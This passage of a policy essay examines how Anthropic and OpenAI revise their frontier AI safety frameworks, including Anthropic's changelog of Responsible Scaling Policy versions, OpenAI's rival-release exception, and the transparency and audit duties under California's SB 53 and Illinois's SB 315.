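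Some of Anthropic's reasons reflect what it learned. Thresholds turned out to be less clear than it had expected. It tried to resolve the doubt with an extensive laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models were available before such studies ended. Unclear tests are a better reason for caution than for dropping a pause, though, and Anthropic says that it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. By its own account, it had already foreseen the difficulty of acting alone. It recognised in 2023 that it would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards by itself, and hoped that governments would help by then. Anthropic learned something when that hope failed, but a promise that depends on outside help should include a plan for what happens if the help doesn't come.

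The timing also resembles time inconsistency. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had reported that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a documented case about the model's risks, though not to pause automatically, so it was nearing a new obligation under the old norms. Anthropic says it deliberately restructured the policy before it reached the higher levels. Revising early at least avoids changing the rules for a model that has already crossed a threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have kept its commitments.

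### Does a promise with an exit still bind?

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it designated Astra.

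When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. Critics' worry would be understandable, since the clause lets one company's recklessness weaken another's rules.

A promise with an exception can still bind. Someone who promises to meet a friend at six unless the trains are cancelled is still committed, because they don't control the trains and the friend can check whether they ran. OpenAI doesn't control its rivals' releases either. But the check is weaker in its case, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether lowering its own would add much risk.

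The clause also guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI's scored 80. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 30, OpenAI could drop to 31 and still meet the condition that it stay more protective. The least careful developer would then set the minimum for every developer with a similar clause.

The condition about overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but it can fail when several companies apply it separately. Suppose the reckless model creates a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each of five other developers would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each could plausibly call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to about 3 percent. A better clause would require each company to consider the total risk if others in its position also relaxed their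 safeguards.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy both take account of rivals, but they differ in what happens when evidence about those rivals is poor. OpenAI must confirm that a rival is unsafe before loosening its own rules, so the strict rules continue if it can't confirm this. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to delay if it has neither. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" and will have to use its best judgement. OpenAI's commitment is therefore stronger on this point, although both companies judge the evidence themselves.

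### Telling learning from backsliding

A framework that was never loosened would be suspicious, since nobody gets every safeguard right the first time. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, had good evidence for relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA. The record in Anthropic's changelog and its page of updates describing each version (Anthropic, 2026) is more mixed.

| Date | Version | Some of the changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
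|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three; a new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The third level's security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
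| February 2026 | 3.0 | No general duty to pause; new public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | A clearer threshold for AI research; confirmation that Anthropic may always choose to pause | Little change, according to Anthropic |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Trustees may request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
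| May 2026 | 3.3 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Depends on the model |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, according to its title page, and was the fifth version in under five months. The direction of a change does not by itself show whether the company learned something or gave in to pressure, but the way the company made the change can help show which.

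Published reasons are the easiest sign to check, provided they concern the risk and not just the company's convenience. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval from three months to six. It explained that the short interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of well. Other experts can dispute that reason, which matters because extending a deadline after missing it could look self-serving.

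Changing a norm while a decision under it is pending is a worse sign. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring the third level's security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it put that level into effect for a new model. It argued that the risk of a few employees stealing a model mattered much less than the risk of many users getting past its safeguards. That may be right, but the company was judging the argument when a stricter standard could have delayed a product, and people find it hard to be impartial in that position.

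Advance notice would reduce this problem. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a changed policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. If a company released a new model every four months but had to wait six months for any loosening to take effect, a looser rule would come too late for the model awaiting release. A company that wanted the change because it had learned something would still want it six months later. The delay would do some harm if the old rule was pointless, but that mistake would be easier to undo than a catastrophe.

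The delay should apply only when a company loosens its rules, because it needs to be able to tighten them the same day a new danger appears. Anthropic can do this without revising its policy, since it is always free to do more than the policy requires. But its formal procedure is the same for loosening and tightening. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company.

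Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, without its approval. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report containing that argument. Oddly, the trustees can therefore veto some applications of the norm but not its revision. A board that expected them to refuse could, in principle, rewrite the rule that gives them the veto, though it would have to do so in public.

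Companies can also loosen a framework by changing which risks it covers. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same revision made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category. OpenAI had not relaxed any safeguard and still restricted political manipulation through other policies, but a score on a persuasion test could no longer trigger a duty under the framework. Anyone who compares versions of a framework therefore needs to check for changes in its definitions as well as its commitments.

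### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must write and publish a frontier AI framework. They choose most of its content, but once they have published it, the law requires them to implement and comply with it.

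A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has complied. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have these duties.

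The law thus requires a company to publish its reasons, but it leaves out the other protections. Without anyone's approval, a company can loosen its framework, release a model under the new rules the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The company is also the first to judge whether a modification is "material". Anthropic called its 2025 change on insiders a minor revision to a footnote, but the change meant that a security standard no longer covered one class of possible thieves. If a developer called a similar change minor today, the attorney general might reasonably disagree.

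A more basic difficulty is that the framework a company designates under the law may not contain its strongest promises. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California's SB 53, and explained that its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some promises appear in both kinds of document, but if a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company can probably weaken it without having to justify the change under SB 53.

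Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping separate documents. The Californian law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, while OpenAI's framework is about harms many times larger. A company might also fear that every ambitious goal in a binding text could lead to a lawsuit. That fear is understandable, but it means that a law requiring companies to keep their promises also gives them a reason to promise less in the document it covers.

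Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which California does not require, making it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own compliance. But an auditor who measures a company against its own framework can find a broken promise more easily than an inadequate one. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes." If the company had loosened a duty the month before, the reviewer would check only the looser version. Auditors would be more useful if they also compared successive versions of the framework and reported which changes came shortly before a model release.

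The auditor's independence matters as much as its task. For the outside reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic rules out organisations with a financial stake in the company and wants to avoid those whose income comes entirely from Anthropic and similar companies. The same conditions would make sense for any auditor that a developer chooses and pays.

SB 53, by contrast, leaves its revision to the legislature. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must consider how the technology has developed and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Developers can lobby over the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither they nor the department can change it.
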